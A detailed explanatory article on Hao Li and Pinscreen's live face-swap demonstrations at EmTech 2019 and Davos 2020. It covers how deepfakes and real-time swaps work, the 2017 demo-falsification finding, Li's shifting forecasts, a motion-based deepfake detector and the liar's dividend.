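# Hao Li's live face-swap demonstrations at EmTech and the World Economic Forum

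## Hao Li, Pinscreen and how a live face swap works

Hao Li is a computer scientist who builds software for capturing, animating and replacing human faces. He is co-founder and chief executive of Pinscreen, a Los Angeles company. In September 2019, at MIT Technology Review's EmTech conference, he put a live imitation of Vladimir Putin's face on a journalist. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, visitors to a Pinscreen installation saw themselves on screen with celebrities' faces, and Li gave a talk on the dangers of the technology.

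Both demonstrations were face swaps, in which software replaces the face of a person in a video with someone else's but keeps the first person's expressions and head movements. The person in front of the camera is called the performer, and the face that replaces theirs, here Putin's or a celebrity's, is called the source face. Face swaps are a type of deepfake, which is video, images or audio of a person made or altered with machine learning to look or sound real. Synthetic media is a broader term for anything AI generates or alters, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

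### Li's work on faces

Li earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich, where in 2009 he and his colleagues built a system that animated a digital face live from a performer's expressions. It used a depth sensor and needed no markers on the skin. The team turned a version of it into a product, Faceshift, which Apple bought in 2015. The Los Angeles Times credits Li's research with helping Apple make Animoji, the cartoon faces on the iPhone X that copy the user's expressions.

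Li joined the University of Southern California (USC) in 2013 and later ran a graphics laboratory there. MIT Technology Review's *The world's top deepfake artist is wrestling with the monster he created* describes how actors visited the lab to be scanned inside a sphere of lights and cameras, which recorded the shape of their faces, their expressions and their skin down to the pores. Li had no such scan for his best-known film job, *Furious 7*, because Paul Walker had not been scanned before he died in a car accident halfway through shooting. Walker's two brothers took turns acting in his place, and the effects team used Li's facial tracking technology to paste Walker's face onto their bodies in more than 200 scenes. Axios' *Bogus Putin interview reveals a real deepfake threat* (2019) partly credits Pinscreen for this, but Li did the work in 2014 as a visiting professor at the effects studio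 Weta Digital, and Pinscreen was founded in 2015.

Pinscreen started out making avatars, animated 3D heads that its software builds from a single photograph. By June 2018 it had raised $3.8 million in venture funding, according to the Los Angeles Times, with SoftBank Ventures Korea among the backers. In *5 Q’s for Hao Li*, an interview with Joshua New for the Center for Data Innovation, Li called deepfakes "mostly a side project" to raise awareness. He said the real aim was a platform for digitizing people, who could then try on clothes in a virtual fitting room or meet in virtual reality.

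Pinscreen's business has since moved much closer to the side project. It now sells visual effects to film and television producers: face replacement, de-aging, facial reenactment (making a pictured person's own face move as another person's does) and lip synchronization, which can match an actor's mouth movements to dubbed dialogue. The World Economic Forum's biographical page, *Hao Li*, lists the film *Slumberland*, the series *Fallout* and *The Wizard of Oz at Sphere* among Pinscreen's projects. Li left USC in 2020 and spent two years as a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. He still runs Pinscreen and is now a full professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, where he is dean of the undergraduate division and director of the Metaverse Center.

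### An ordinary deepfake, step by step

Most face swaps that spread online from late 2017 used an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list.

Making a face swap begins with collecting pictures of two people, typically hundreds or thousands of video frames of each. Variety matters more than quantity, so the pictures should show each head at many angles, with the mouth open and shut, and in different lighting. Software then finds the face in every frame, crops it and turns it to a standard position.

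The next step is to train one encoder, E, for both people and a separate decoder for each, P for the performer and S for the source face. Training adjusts all three until P(E(x)) is close to x for any picture x of the performer, and S(E(y)) is close to y for any picture y of the source face. Because both decoders use the same encoder, the encoder's list of numbers tends to hold what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the tilt of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light. The details that make each face recognizable end up in that person's decoder.

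To make the swap, the software encodes a picture of the performer, x, and decodes it with the source person's decoder, S. The result, S(E(x)), is the source face with the performer's expression. Training never included this combination, so nothing guarantees a good result. The swap tends to work better the more the two sets of pictures overlap. If the source face never laughs in the collected footage, S will produce a poor laugh.

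Finally, the software puts the generated face back into the frame, shifts its colours toward those of the surrounding skin and softens the edge. Everything outside the patch (hair, ears, neck, body, usually most of the forehead) still belongs to the performer, so careful makers choose a performer who resembles the source. They also repair bad frames in the finished video by hand and throw out shots they cannot fix.

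### What changes when the swap is live

A live system can do its training in advance, just as an ordinary deepfake does. During the performance it has to run through this sequence for every frame from the camera:

1. Find the face and track it, usually by following points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A hand across the face or a sharp turn of the head can break the tracking.
2. Encode the expression and pose, that is, turn the performer's face into the numbers that will drive the source face.
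3. Generate the source face with that expression, at that angle.
4. Match the light. The source face may come from press photographs, and the performer may be standing under a blue stage lamp.
5. Blend the new face into the frame.
6. Display the result.

All of this must happen fast enough that the altered picture follows the performer without noticeable delay. At 25 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds. Suppose, for illustration, that finding and encoding the face takes 8 milliseconds, generating the new one 20, light and blending 7, and capture and display 5. Together these steps take the full 40 milliseconds. If the operator then doubles the face's width and height from 256 to 512 pixels to make it sharper, the network has four times as many pixels to fill. If its running time grows in proportion, generation alone takes 80 milliseconds, which brings the total to 100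 milliseconds and reduces the picture to ten frames a second.

Engineers can raise the frame rate by overlapping the work, so that one processor tracks the next frame while another is still generating the current face. The frame rate then depends only on the slowest step. But each picture is still delayed by the total time of all the steps, and if performers see a smile appear well after they smile, the screen no longer seems like a mirror. A faster graphics card helps more, as does a smaller network, though the smaller network produces less detail.

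The maker of a recorded deepfake doesn't face these constraints. One minute of video at 25 frames a second is 1,500 frames. If each frame takes ten seconds to compute, 250 times the time available live, a home computer can finish the job overnight, in a little over four hours.

A live face swap has other handicaps besides speed. Software working on a recording can steady a flickering face by comparing each frame with the ones before and after it, but a live system can use later frames only by waiting for them, which adds a delay of 40 milliseconds per frame. Nobody can repair a live frame by hand or drop a bad shot. The performer may also be a passerby whose hairline and glasses don't match the target's. Axios's description of the Putin swap at EmTech is consistent with these limits. It reported a clear line between the new face and the journalist's forehead, which is a failure of blending,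 and a mouth that often looked odd. Mouths are hard in any deepfake because teeth and tongue appear and vanish within a few frames.

### Face2Face and paGAN

Faces could already be manipulated live before 2019. In 2016 Justus Thies and colleagues presented Face2Face, which altered existing video in real time with an ordinary webcam. Their demonstration clips included footage of Putin. Face2Face is a reenactment system, which applies a performer's facial movements to video of a politician and keeps the politician's own face, body and room. A face swap instead puts the politician's face on video of the performer, whose body and room remain visible. A forger who wants to change what a president appeared to say in a recorded speech would use reenactment, while a swap would be the more natural choice for joining a video call as the president.

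Face2Face used adjustable 3D head models rather than a neural network that generates faces. It fitted one model to the performer and another to the person in the video, each with settings for identity, expression, pose and lighting. For every frame, it copied the performer's expression settings to the other model and drew the result over the original face. For the inside of the mouth, it searched existing footage of the person for a frame in which their mouth had nearly the right shape, and reused the mouth from that frame. The method therefore needed a stretch of video of that person.

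Pinscreen's paGAN, which Koki Nagano, Li and colleagues published in 2018, needs one photograph of a face. The name stands for "photoreal avatar GAN". A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so as the second improves, the first has to make more convincing images. In paGAN, the first network receives the photograph and a guide, drawn from a 3D head model, to the expression, viewpoint and gaze direction the user wants. It returns an image of the same person's face that matches the guide. If the mouth is closed in the photograph, the network invents plausible teeth and a mouth interior.

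Running such a network for every frame would use up much of the 40 milliseconds, and it would take far longer on a phone of that era. So paGAN can run the network ahead of time. The network generates the face in a fixed set of key expressions, and the software stores each one as a texture, a flat skin image that wraps around the 3D head. During the performance, the tracker measures how much of each key expression the performer is showing, and the software mixes the stored textures in those proportions. If the expression is 70 percent neutral and 30 percent smile, the skin is 0.7 times the neutral texture plus 0.3 times the smiling one. This takes a few multiplications per pixel, which a phone can manage. The software handles the eyes and the inside of the mouth separately, because simple mixing would look wrong there. The patent database TREA lists a Pinscreen patent from January 2021 under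 the paper's subtitle, "Real-time avatars using dynamic textures".

paGAN produces a complete moving head, and a face swap would still need the blending described above. In his interview with New, Li said that deepfake software is built to swap and blend one face onto another, while Pinscreen generates a whole avatar without hours of training or a large collection of pictures. These lower requirements worried Sam Gregory, director of the human rights group Witness. He told MIT Technology Review that Li and others were trying to make "one-image, mobile, and real-time deepfakes", and that he was concerned about tools that more people could get and fewer could control. People with little video of themselves online have some protection from the autoencoder method, but almost none from a method that needs only one photograph.

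### The dispute over the 2017 demonstration

An audience at a live demonstration mostly has to trust that the computer is doing the work in real time. Two years before EmTech, a Pinscreen demonstration led to a lawsuit and two investigations over whether the computer had done so.

On 1 August 2017 Li and several Pinscreen employees appeared at Real-Time Live!, a stage show at SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Li told the audience that they would build a high-quality 3D avatar from a single image. Iman Sadeghi, then Pinscreen's vice president of engineering, photographed himself with a webcam, and a few seconds later an animated 3D model of his head appeared on screen. He then clicked on photographs of other people, and models of their heads appeared too. Pinscreen dismissed Sadeghi six days after the show.

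Sadeghi sued in June 2018. He alleged that Pinscreen had presented manually prepared results as automatic, that Li fired him for objecting, and that Pinscreen employees then attacked him to get back a work laptop. Much of the complaint is about the avatars' hair. Sadeghi said that in January 2017, while still at Google, he had asked Li in writing whether the software generated it automatically, that Li had said yes, and that he had changed jobs relying on that answer. Li told the Los Angeles Times that the allegations were "100% false". He said that he had fired Sadeghi for being "unproductive", that there had been no assault, and that the company's app proved the technology worked.

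Sadeghi also complained to USC and the ACM, and Retraction Watch, a site that covers corrections and misconduct in science, reported both outcomes in January 2023. A consultant for USC's investigation committee examined the code from the presentation and found that Pinscreen had built all the avatars beforehand, and that the model of Sadeghi's head would have appeared regardless of what picture the webcam took. The committee concluded that Li had knowingly presented a falsified demonstration "with the intention to mislead the audience". The quotation is from a version of the report that Sadeghi posted on his website. USC's engineering school did not answer Retraction Watch's request for comment, and Retraction Watch did not report any penalty from the university.

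Li denied any fabrication. In his response to USC, he said the rules allowed preloaded avatars in case the connection failed, and he cited letters from SIGGRAPH organizers in support. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether Li could use stored avatars without telling the audience than about whether the avatars existed. Having a backup for a bad connection is reasonable, but it is a weaker explanation for a program that would show Sadeghi's head no matter who sat in front of the camera, if the consultant read the code correctly.

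The ACM did not accept Li's defence. In its decision letter of 14 September 2022, it found that the presentation "falsely presented pre-generated images as dynamically created", and that the falsification extended to a related article in its journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics*. It called the violation severe, ordered the retraction of that article and of the paper accompanying the presentation, and banned Li for five years from submitting work to ACM publications or serving them in any official role. Retraction Watch reported that the retractions would follow soon. Sadeghi, as a co-author, received the same penalties. He asked the ACM to reconsider, arguing that he had reported the falsification and that Li had coerced him into taking part. In 2020, between the lawsuit and the ACM's decision, Li won the "Best in Show" award at Real-Time Live! for another system.

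The lawsuit moved more slowly. The California Court of Appeal's *Sadeghi v. Li* (2023) revived the battery and emotional distress claims against Li, which a lower court had thrown out, and upheld the dismissal of the claims for invasion of privacy and interference with contract. It also allowed Sadeghi to rewrite his fraud claims, which had failed because he never stated that he earned more at Google than at Pinscreen. (He put the difference at $8,636 a month.) Two weeks earlier, the same court's *Sadeghi v. Chen* (2023) had revived the battery and distress claims against three Pinscreen employees. At this stage judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would add up to a legal claim, so neither ruling settles what happened in 2017. The two sides were still arguing over what the complaint could contain in October 2023, more than five years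 after Sadeghi filed, when a tentative ruling in Trellis' *Sadeghi vs. Pinscreen Inc., et. al* (2023) granted most of the defendants' request to strike parts of its fourth amended version.

USC's finding concerned avatars that Pinscreen said its software had made from a photograph, not the face swaps of 2019 and 2020. The two kinds of demonstration also differ in how they could be faked. Pinscreen's 2017 claim was about how quickly its software could make a head, and a head made earlier and stored would look the same as a new one. In a live swap, everyone expects the operators to have prepared the source face in advance. The claim is that the face follows the performer in real time, which the performer can test by doing something unexpected.

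## The Putin interview at EmTech, September 2019

MIT Technology Review held EmTech 2019 at the MIT Media Lab. In an advertising email, *Innovation in era of AI* (2019), the magazine listed Li's talk as "From Virtual Beings to Deepfakes" and promised attendees a chance to make deepfakes of themselves with the technology he would show on stage.

On Wednesday 18 September the magazine's editor-in-chief, Gideon Lichfield, staged an interview with Vladimir Putin in which he also played Putin. Lichfield asked whether Putin would interfere in American elections again, and the fake Putin demurred. Nobody was trying to deceive the audience. Business Insider's *A fake interview with Vladimir Putin demonstrates how convincing deepfakes could be* (2019) noted that Lichfield hardly hid that he was interviewing himself. The magazine's tweet about the interview, which TechSpot (2019) reproduced, included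 the words "wink wink nudge nudge".

Axios reported that the swap "wouldn't fool anyone" and attributed its poor quality to its being live. Besides the line at the forehead and the odd mouth, the hair was wrong. Putin is balding, but the mask stopped at the forehead, so the Putin on screen had Lichfield's full head of hair. A balding performer would have fixed this mismatch, which did not depend on the quality of the network.

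### Li's forecasts

Li expected the faults to disappear. "Our guess that in two to three years, it's going to be perfect," he said, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that day. He thought nobody would be able to tell a deepfake from a real video by then. He suspected that deepfakes had not already done more harm because they weren't good enough yet and because making a good one still took some work.

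Li said he had recently thought it might be years before anyone could easily make a deepfake, but then a Chinese app came out that let them do it. The app, Zao, needed only one photograph to put a user's face into scenes from films and television shows. It appeared on Friday 30 August and became the most downloaded app in China's iOS store that weekend, according to WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019). One user posted a clip with their face in place of Leonardo DiCaprio's, which had taken under eight seconds to generate.

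Zao's task was easier than that of the software at EmTech, because its makers chose the clips and could presumably pick scenes that swapped well and prepare them beforehand. The fixed menu of clips also limited the damage a user could do. Li told WBUR that disinformation wasn't the biggest concern with such an app, and privacy was a separate problem.

On Friday 20 September, two days after the EmTech talk, Li gave CNBC a much shorter forecast. Business Insider's *A deepfake pioneer says 'perfectly real' manipulated videos are just 6 months away* (2019) reported that he expected "perfectly real" manipulated videos to be accessible to everyday people in six to 12 months. This moved the early end of his range from September 2021 to March 2020. He conceded that most deepfakes were still easy to spot with the naked eye, but said that some were "really, really convincing". When CNBC emailed him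 about the change, he replied that recent developments, including Zao, had led him to "recalibrate". "In some ways, we already know how to do it," he wrote, adding that the rest was a matter of more training data and putting the method into practice.

Zao is a poor explanation for a change of mind between Wednesday and Friday, because the app had been out for nearly three weeks when Li spoke at EmTech, and he discussed it there.

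Li may have been forecasting two different things. At EmTech he was talking about his work with a forensics expert, and "no way to tell" suggests a fake that would defeat expert analysis. On CNBC he was talking about what ordinary people would be able to make, and a video can look perfectly real to a viewer and still fail a forensic test. Both forecasts could then be right, since everyone could have convincing fakes in 2020 and undetectable ones could follow a year or two later. An interview with MEL Magazine that autumn fits this reading. Li expected consumers to have "perfectly real" face swaps within a year, but said only that fakes would become technically indistinguishable from real video "in the near future".

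But Li didn't explain the change that way. His word "recalibrate" suggests that he had revised one forecast, not made a second one about something else. On 2 October WBUR reported that he used to expect fakes indistinguishable from reality in two to three years, and now thought they could arrive in six to 12 months. "The best possible algorithm will not be able to distinguish," he said. This claim, made alongside the shorter forecast, covers forensic software as well as human eyes.

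Li was more cautious in his interview with the Center for Data Innovation, published on 11 October. He told New that he "wouldn't be surprised" if software could consistently generate completely convincing deepfakes "in a year or two". He also said that it was already possible in some ways to make fakes that could defeat the best forensics, with help from a visual effects team and by deliberately reducing the video's quality.

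| Date in 2019 | Li's estimate | What he expected | Period it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September, EmTech | Two to three years | "Perfect" deepfakes, with no way to tell | September 2021 to September 2022 |
| 20 September, CNBC | Six to 12 months | "Perfectly real" videos within everyday people's reach | March to September 2020 |
| 2 October, WBUR | As soon as six to 12 months | Fakes that the best algorithm cannot distinguish | April to October 2020 |
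| 11 October, New | A year or two | "Completely convincing" deepfakes, generated consistently | October 2020 to October 2021 |

Li didn't say how to test any of these forecasts. He left out how long or sharp the video would be and who would be trying to detect the fake. The forecasts are best taken as an expert's impressions of a fast-moving field, and he was evidently unsure of the date by a year or more.

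### The detector

At EmTech, Li said that detecting perfect deepfakes would require "a different approach", and that he was working on one with Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The collaboration grew out of MediFor, a media forensics programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to InsideHook's *Deepfake Pioneer Hao Li on the Dangers of His Technology*, the programme's manager asked Li to show his fakes to its researchers. Li then began making deepfakes for Farid to try to detect, and refining them to evade his methods.

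Many detectors of the time looked for flaws in the picture. One counted blinks, because people in early face swaps blinked too rarely or not at all. Soon after its inventors published the idea, newer deepfake software added blinking. Detectors of this kind would fail if the picture became perfect. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2019), which Li co-wrote, looked instead at how a person moves, since Lichfield would still move like himself even under a flawless Putin mask.

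The method starts with free software that measures 16 facial movements in every frame, such as raising the inner eyebrow or wrinkling the nose. The researchers added four more measurements, for a total of 20: the nod of the head, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. They left out blinking because it didn't distinguish people well enough, though Li used it as an example when he explained the method to New.

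They then cut the video into overlapping ten-second clips. For every pair of measurements, a and b, they calculated the Pearson correlation over the clip:

r = cov(a, b) / (σₐ σ_b)

cov(a, b) is the covariance, which is positive when a and b tend to rise together, and σₐ and σ_b are their standard deviations. The correlation r lies between −1 and 1. If a speaker's mouth always widens as the upper lip rises, r for that pair is close to 1. If the two movements have no linear relationship, r is close to 0. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 numbers, used as the speaker's motion signature.

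The last step is a one-class support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary around the signatures in genuine clips of one person. A new clip scores positive if it falls inside the boundary and negative if it falls outside. The program needs no other training data, so nobody has to collect examples of every new type of fake. The researchers considered training it to separate Barack Obama from random people, but it would then have classified almost all the deepfakes of Obama as genuine, because their signatures were closer to his than to a stranger's.

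Agarwal and colleagues built models for Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren, mostly from formal speeches and interviews on YouTube. The usable footage ranged from 2.2 hours for Warren to 12.5 hours for Obama. The team tested each model on comic impersonators of the politician and on face swaps that put the politician's face on those impersonators. They also tested the Obama model on fakes that altered only his mouth and on fakes, based on Pinscreen's paGAN, in which a performer controlled Obama's whole face.

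*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine clip scores higher than a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For ten-second face swaps, the AUC ranged from 0.90 for Trump to 0.98 for Warren, with Obama at 0.95. The method also remained accurate under heavy compression, which often destroys the traces other detectors rely on. When the researchers compressed the Obama face swaps further, the AUC of a leading image-based detector fell from 0.84 to 0.71, while a version of the motion detector that used only the 29 most useful pairs stayed at 0.93.

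Even with an AUC of 0.95, the detector would wrongly reject many genuine clips in a newsroom. If an editor set the threshold so that only 1 percent of face swaps passed as genuine, the detector would recognize 61 percent of genuine Obama clips and 31 percent of genuine Trump clips when each clip lasted ten seconds. With whole segments of Obama, which are longer, the figure rises to 96 percent.

Fakes that changed only the mouth were harder to catch, because the rest of the face still moved like Obama's. The AUC for these was 0.83 with all 190 pairs and 0.95 with the selected 29. But the researchers chose those 29 using a sample of the fakes, so the detector might do worse on a new kind of fake.

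The setting affected the detector's accuracy most. The team had trained the Obama model on his weekly addresses, in which he spoke to the camera. When they tested it on interviews, in which he looked at the interviewer or paused and looked down while he thought, the AUC for ten-second clips fell to 0.61, not far above chance. Adding some interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82. A fake interview with a president, like the one at EmTech, would therefore have been hard to detect unless the detector had been trained on many real interviews with him.

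Presidents at least have plenty of real interviews, but a private person whose face someone takes from a single photograph usually doesn't, so the method can do little for them. Boháček and Farid later added gestures and voice to the signature, but their version still learns from several hours of authentic video and is also meant for world leaders. Forgers may eventually copy the signature too. Li told New that future videos might reproduce the target's movements accurately. In The Daily Beast's *Political Hoaxers Beware*, published in June 2019, Farid said that new ways of making fakes appeared every few weeks, with "not nearly as many advances on the detection side".

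By October Li was suggesting a different answer, telling WBUR that it might be better to analyse the intention behind a video than to ask whether it was fake, and that social media platforms could use AI to pick out harmless videos such as satire. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, quoted in MEL Magazine, thought that automating such decisions would make errors or censorship more likely, and that defining satire or fake news was a huge philosophical question. Judging intention would also leave the original problem unsolved, because people watching a video of a president confessing to a crime would still need to know whether the president said it.

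### The press coverage

Axios opened with the staged interview and immediately told readers that the swap was glitchy. MIT Technology Review devoted its report to the forecast and Zao, and didn't describe the swap. On 19 September, Business Insider mentioned both the glitches and the hair, but promised convincing deepfakes "in real-time in just a matter of years" in its headline. The forecast it quoted from Li was about perfect deepfakes in general, and he hadn't given a date for live ones.

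After the CNBC interview, attention shifted to Li's forecast. His institute at USC posted the segment as *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019). Business Insider led its second article with the new date and no longer mentioned the swap's faults. TechSpot also led with the forecast, but noted that the Putin example "wasn't particularly convincing" and was a live demonstration.

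Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer* focused on Li's change of date, writing, "Last week, he thought we had three years." It distinguished the two forecasts but made them sound more alike than they were. It reported that Li had told EmTech that easy-to-use tools for making fakes undetectable to the naked eye were two to three years away. The remarks quoted by MIT Technology Review don't attach that date to easy-to-use tools or limit the forecast to what the naked eye can see. Futurism also said the new approach to detection wasn't yet clear, although The Daily Beast had described it three months earlier.

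Other outlets combined the two forecasts. The phrase "virtually undetectable" was originally MIT Technology Review's paraphrase of what Li expected "within a few years", but Business Insider and TechSpot quoted it as his own words. An Agence France-Presse story, published by The Citizen as *'Perfectly real' deepfake videos likely publicly accessible within six months*, reported that Li had told CNBC that "perfectly real" and "virtually undetectable" deepfakes were as little as six months away. The Star (2019) ran the same story on 24 September. By mid-October, Threatpost's *A Deepfake Deep Dive into the Murky World of Digital Imitation* had reported that Li expected "completely undetectable" deepfakes in as soon as six months.

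Li had given the press some grounds for this. He told CNBC that there would "soon" be no way to detect deepfakes, though the remarks that outlets quoted didn't include a date. By 2 October he was giving WBUR much the same forecast that Agence France-Presse had attributed to him.

Li was less alarmed about the consequences than the headline writers were. "I don't even think that deepfakes are the real threat," he told WBUR, because people could spread disinformation without them. When MEL Magazine asked what would happen if a stranger gave the police a fake video of someone committing a crime, he replied that people would learn to doubt video. He compared deepfakes to Photoshop, which he said "hasn't ruined our lives."

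## The Davos installation and talk, January 2020

In July 2019, before EmTech, Pinscreen ran a face-swap booth at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, where visitors could exchange their faces for those of Bruce Lee, Neil Armstrong or Audrey Hepburn. Cui (2019), in *World Economic Forum*, covered the booth for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. Kyle Nicholas San, a Pinscreen engineer, told Cui that the software worked from "one single input image" and that people could use it to make realistic fake news.

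Li had been involved with the Forum since 2018, at first writing about the social effects of virtual and augmented reality. He told the visual effects site fxguide, in *Real-time “deepfakes”*, that the Forum invited Pinscreen to Dalian to find out how people would react. He said that the booth was one of the highlights of the meeting, and that the Forum asked for a more capable version and a talk at Davos the following January.

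The World Economic Forum's biography of Li now gives too late a date for Pinscreen's early real-time deepfake technologies, which it describes as "unveiled" at Davos in 2020. The Putin swap at EmTech moved live, as Axios reported four months before Davos. Cui didn't report whether the swapped faces in Dalian did. The network behind the swap may have been new at Davos. According to fxguide's *Pinscreen’s advanced face AI & neural rendering*, a follow-up article from 2020, Pinscreen first demonstrated the network publicly there.

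### The installation

The Forum included the installation in its arts programme under the name "Deepfaked". The World Economic Forum's *The hidden arts festival at the 2020 Annual Meeting in Davos* also lists a virtual-reality experience of being a rainforest tree and a dinner in the dark. The listing describes the installation as placing participants "into manipulated videos", which fits Zao better, because visitors at Davos saw themselves on video with only their faces changed.

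Visitors who walked up to a screen that worked like a mirror saw a celebrity's face making their expressions. Li told fxguide that the camera was a standard Logitech webcam, which records colour but not depth. His 2009 system had needed a depth sensor. He said the software processed 25 frames a second. Reaching that speed took a new machine learning method and a lot of low-level tuning for the latest graphics cards. fxguide later gave the rate as 30.

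The available faces included Leonardo DiCaprio, Will Smith, Michelle Obama, the footballer Lionel Messi, the K-pop singer Jennie and Theresa May, the former British prime minister. A Forum photographer photographed the musician will.i.am at the screen with Will Smith's face. Li said that thousands of people tried the installation, including celebrities and world leaders, and that even those who knew about deepfakes hadn't expected them to work in real time yet.

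Thick glasses caused trouble, though Li said thin frames were fine, and Pinscreen hadn't trained the system on anyone wearing glasses. He was more confident about lighting, and said that if someone held up a bulb and changed its colour, the new face would change with it. Asked whether the system could handle a turning head, he pointed to videos Pinscreen had made with the Brazilian broadcaster Globo rather than anything at Davos. Visitors kept their own hair, as Gideon Lichfield had at EmTech, and Li called swapping the whole head "an interesting future direction".

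### What "zero-shot" meant

Li described the system as "zero-shot", a machine-learning term that usually means a system can handle something it has had no examples of. Here that was the visitor's face, whereas Pinscreen had trained the system on tens of thousands of frames of each celebrity.

In an ordinary face swap, S(E(x)), the encoder E has been trained on many pictures of the performer. Pinscreen couldn't do that for someone who had just walked up. Li told fxguide that the company instead trained a network on lots of people's faces, so that it could convert any of them into one fixed intermediate form, which fxguide described as a "character" at the core of the software. If M is that conversion and T produces a chosen celebrity from the intermediate form, the swap is T(M(x)). M can handle a new visitor's face because it was trained on enough other people. The trouble with glasses fits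 this account, because no one in M's training data wore them.

fxguide reported that a swap between two known people took more than a day of training. If 1,000 visitors each wanted to try six celebrities, training all 6,000 pairings on one machine would take more than 16 years. With the intermediate form, Pinscreen needed to prepare only the shared network and the six celebrities.

Visitors could take on only the faces that Pinscreen had prepared in advance. In Dalian, one photograph of the celebrity had been enough, but the Davos system needed more because Pinscreen had given up working from a single photograph in order to improve the picture. Sam Gregory feared deepfakes that were live, mobile and made from one image, but the Davos system met only the first of these conditions.

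Tens of thousands of frames is not much footage. At 25 frames a second, 20,000 frames last just over 13 minutes and 90,000 last an hour. Many executives and local politicians have that much varied video online. Zero-shot capability is mostly a convenience for an impersonator, who can film their own face for as long as they like. It matters much more to a company whose product has to work immediately on any customer.

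### Whether the swap ran live

Given the dispute over Pinscreen's 2017 avatars, a video from the company is weak evidence that a demonstration ran live. BBC News' *Deepfake videos* is a silent clip, supplied by Pinscreen, in which the company's Jaewoo Seo takes on the six celebrities' faces in turn. The BBC's caption places the scene at Davos. 80 Level, a trade site for game artists, reported in *Pinscreen's Real-Time DeepFake Demo* that Pinscreen had set up its demo at its Los Angeles offices. The BBC and 80 Level may have shown the same footage.

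Visitors from outside the company are better witnesses. The BBC reporter Daniel Thomas sat in front of the camera, and in BBC News' *Deepfakes*, published on 24 January, he described DiCaprio, May and Messi appearing over his face in real time. Pinscreen could hardly have prepared clips to match his expressions, and any of the other visitors could have tested the screen by pulling a face. None of this confirms the exact frame rate, which is Pinscreen's own figure.

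Li showed the technology again that August at Real-Time Live!, the same SIGGRAPH show as in 2017, this time appearing as Will Smith. The organizers streamed the event because of the pandemic, according to ACM SIGGRAPH's *Broadcast From Around the World* (2020). Davos is the better evidence because viewers of the stream couldn't step in front of the camera.

### The swap and the prepared clip

Thomas found the live swap impressive but "more comical than sinister", although he thought it might confuse some viewers. Li then showed him an unreleased deepfake of a famous world leader giving a speech, and Thomas judged it impossible to distinguish from the real thing.

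"We are already at the point where you can't tell the difference," Li told him. BBC News opened with this claim and presented the installation as a hint of what Li meant. The clip supports the claim, but the live swap counts against it, at least for live video, because someone who looked at the swap closely found it funny.

fxguide reported that for its best recorded clips, Pinscreen can use a deeper network than it did for the live swap at Davos, drop the shortcuts needed for speed, and train on both people. When the company put the actor Sean Bean's face on fxguide's Mike Seymour, training took about a day and each frame then took just under a second, more than 20 times as long as the live system had per frame.

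Li also told fxguide about a new video, made for a team outside the United States, in which a person famous abroad appeared to say and do things they never had. He could see no real flaws in it with the naked eye. This may be the clip he showed Thomas.

One clip is weak evidence for a general claim. Li chose it, and Thomas knew it was fake before he judged it. In a fair test, people would judge an unlabeled mix of real and fake clips, and their accuracy would be compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Thomas's reaction is good evidence that in January 2020 a leading specialist with time to prepare could make a video that looked real to a journalist. It doesn't show that forensic software would have missed the fake or that ordinary people could have made it, which were the harder parts of Li's forecast from the previous autumn.

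### The talk and Li's warnings

Li gave his talk, "Deepfakes: Do Not Believe What You See", in the World Economic Forum's Betazone series. His institute, the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, announced it on 22 January in *Deepfakes* (2020). The Forum posted a recording without a transcript. In a two-sentence summary in its own *Deepfakes*, the Forum calls deepfakes "a new dimension of fake news" that endangers democracy and vulnerable groups, and promises a discussion of how society should react.

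The danger Li put first in an interview with BBC News that week was that people were already using the existence of deepfakes to discredit genuine video. "You can say it was a deepfake and it's very hard to prove otherwise," he said. Researchers call the advantage people gain from such false claims the liar's dividend.

The liar's dividend depends on what the public believes about fakes in general. Suppose politicians deny every damaging video, genuine or not. Viewers then learn nothing from a denial about a particular video, and have to judge it by how common they think fakes are. If they think one such video in 100 is fake, they will be 99 percent sure this one is real. If they come to think 30 in 100 are fake, their confidence in the same video drops to 70 percent. The liar doesn't need to make a deepfake or know how to, as long as the audience has heard of them.

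The BBC's example was João Doria, the governor of São Paulo. In October 2018, while he was running for the post, videos spread that allegedly showed Doria, who was married, at an orgy. Congresso em Foco's *Doria diz que vídeos de orgia são falsos e pede medidas judiciais* (2018) reported that he called them false and sought legal action. He reportedly blamed his opponent, Márcio França, who condemned the accusation. The BBC reported that Doria claimed the footage was a deepfake, and that nobody had been able to prove conclusively that it wasn't.

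This is a case of the liar's dividend only if the footage was genuine. If it was fake, someone tried to swing an election against Doria with a forged video, which is another danger Li described. More than a year later, the BBC still couldn't say whether the footage was genuine, which shows how long such doubt can last.

Li considered election disinformation the greater threat. He said fake news was already manipulating elections and sophisticated deepfakes would make the problem worse, because a correction might come too late. The BBC contrasted such fakes with a crude, easily spotted clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. That clip was real footage, slowed down to make her seem to slur her words, and it still spread widely. It therefore fits better with Li's remark to WBUR in October that deepfakes weren't the real threat than with his comments at Davos, where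 he sounded much more worried.

He also thought deepfakes could be more dangerous in developing countries where fewer people have the skills to judge what they see online. "You could even spread stuff that got people killed," he said. The BBC article has no example, but the reasoning doesn't depend on perfect fakes, because a cruder forgery can fool viewers who have less practice checking videos.

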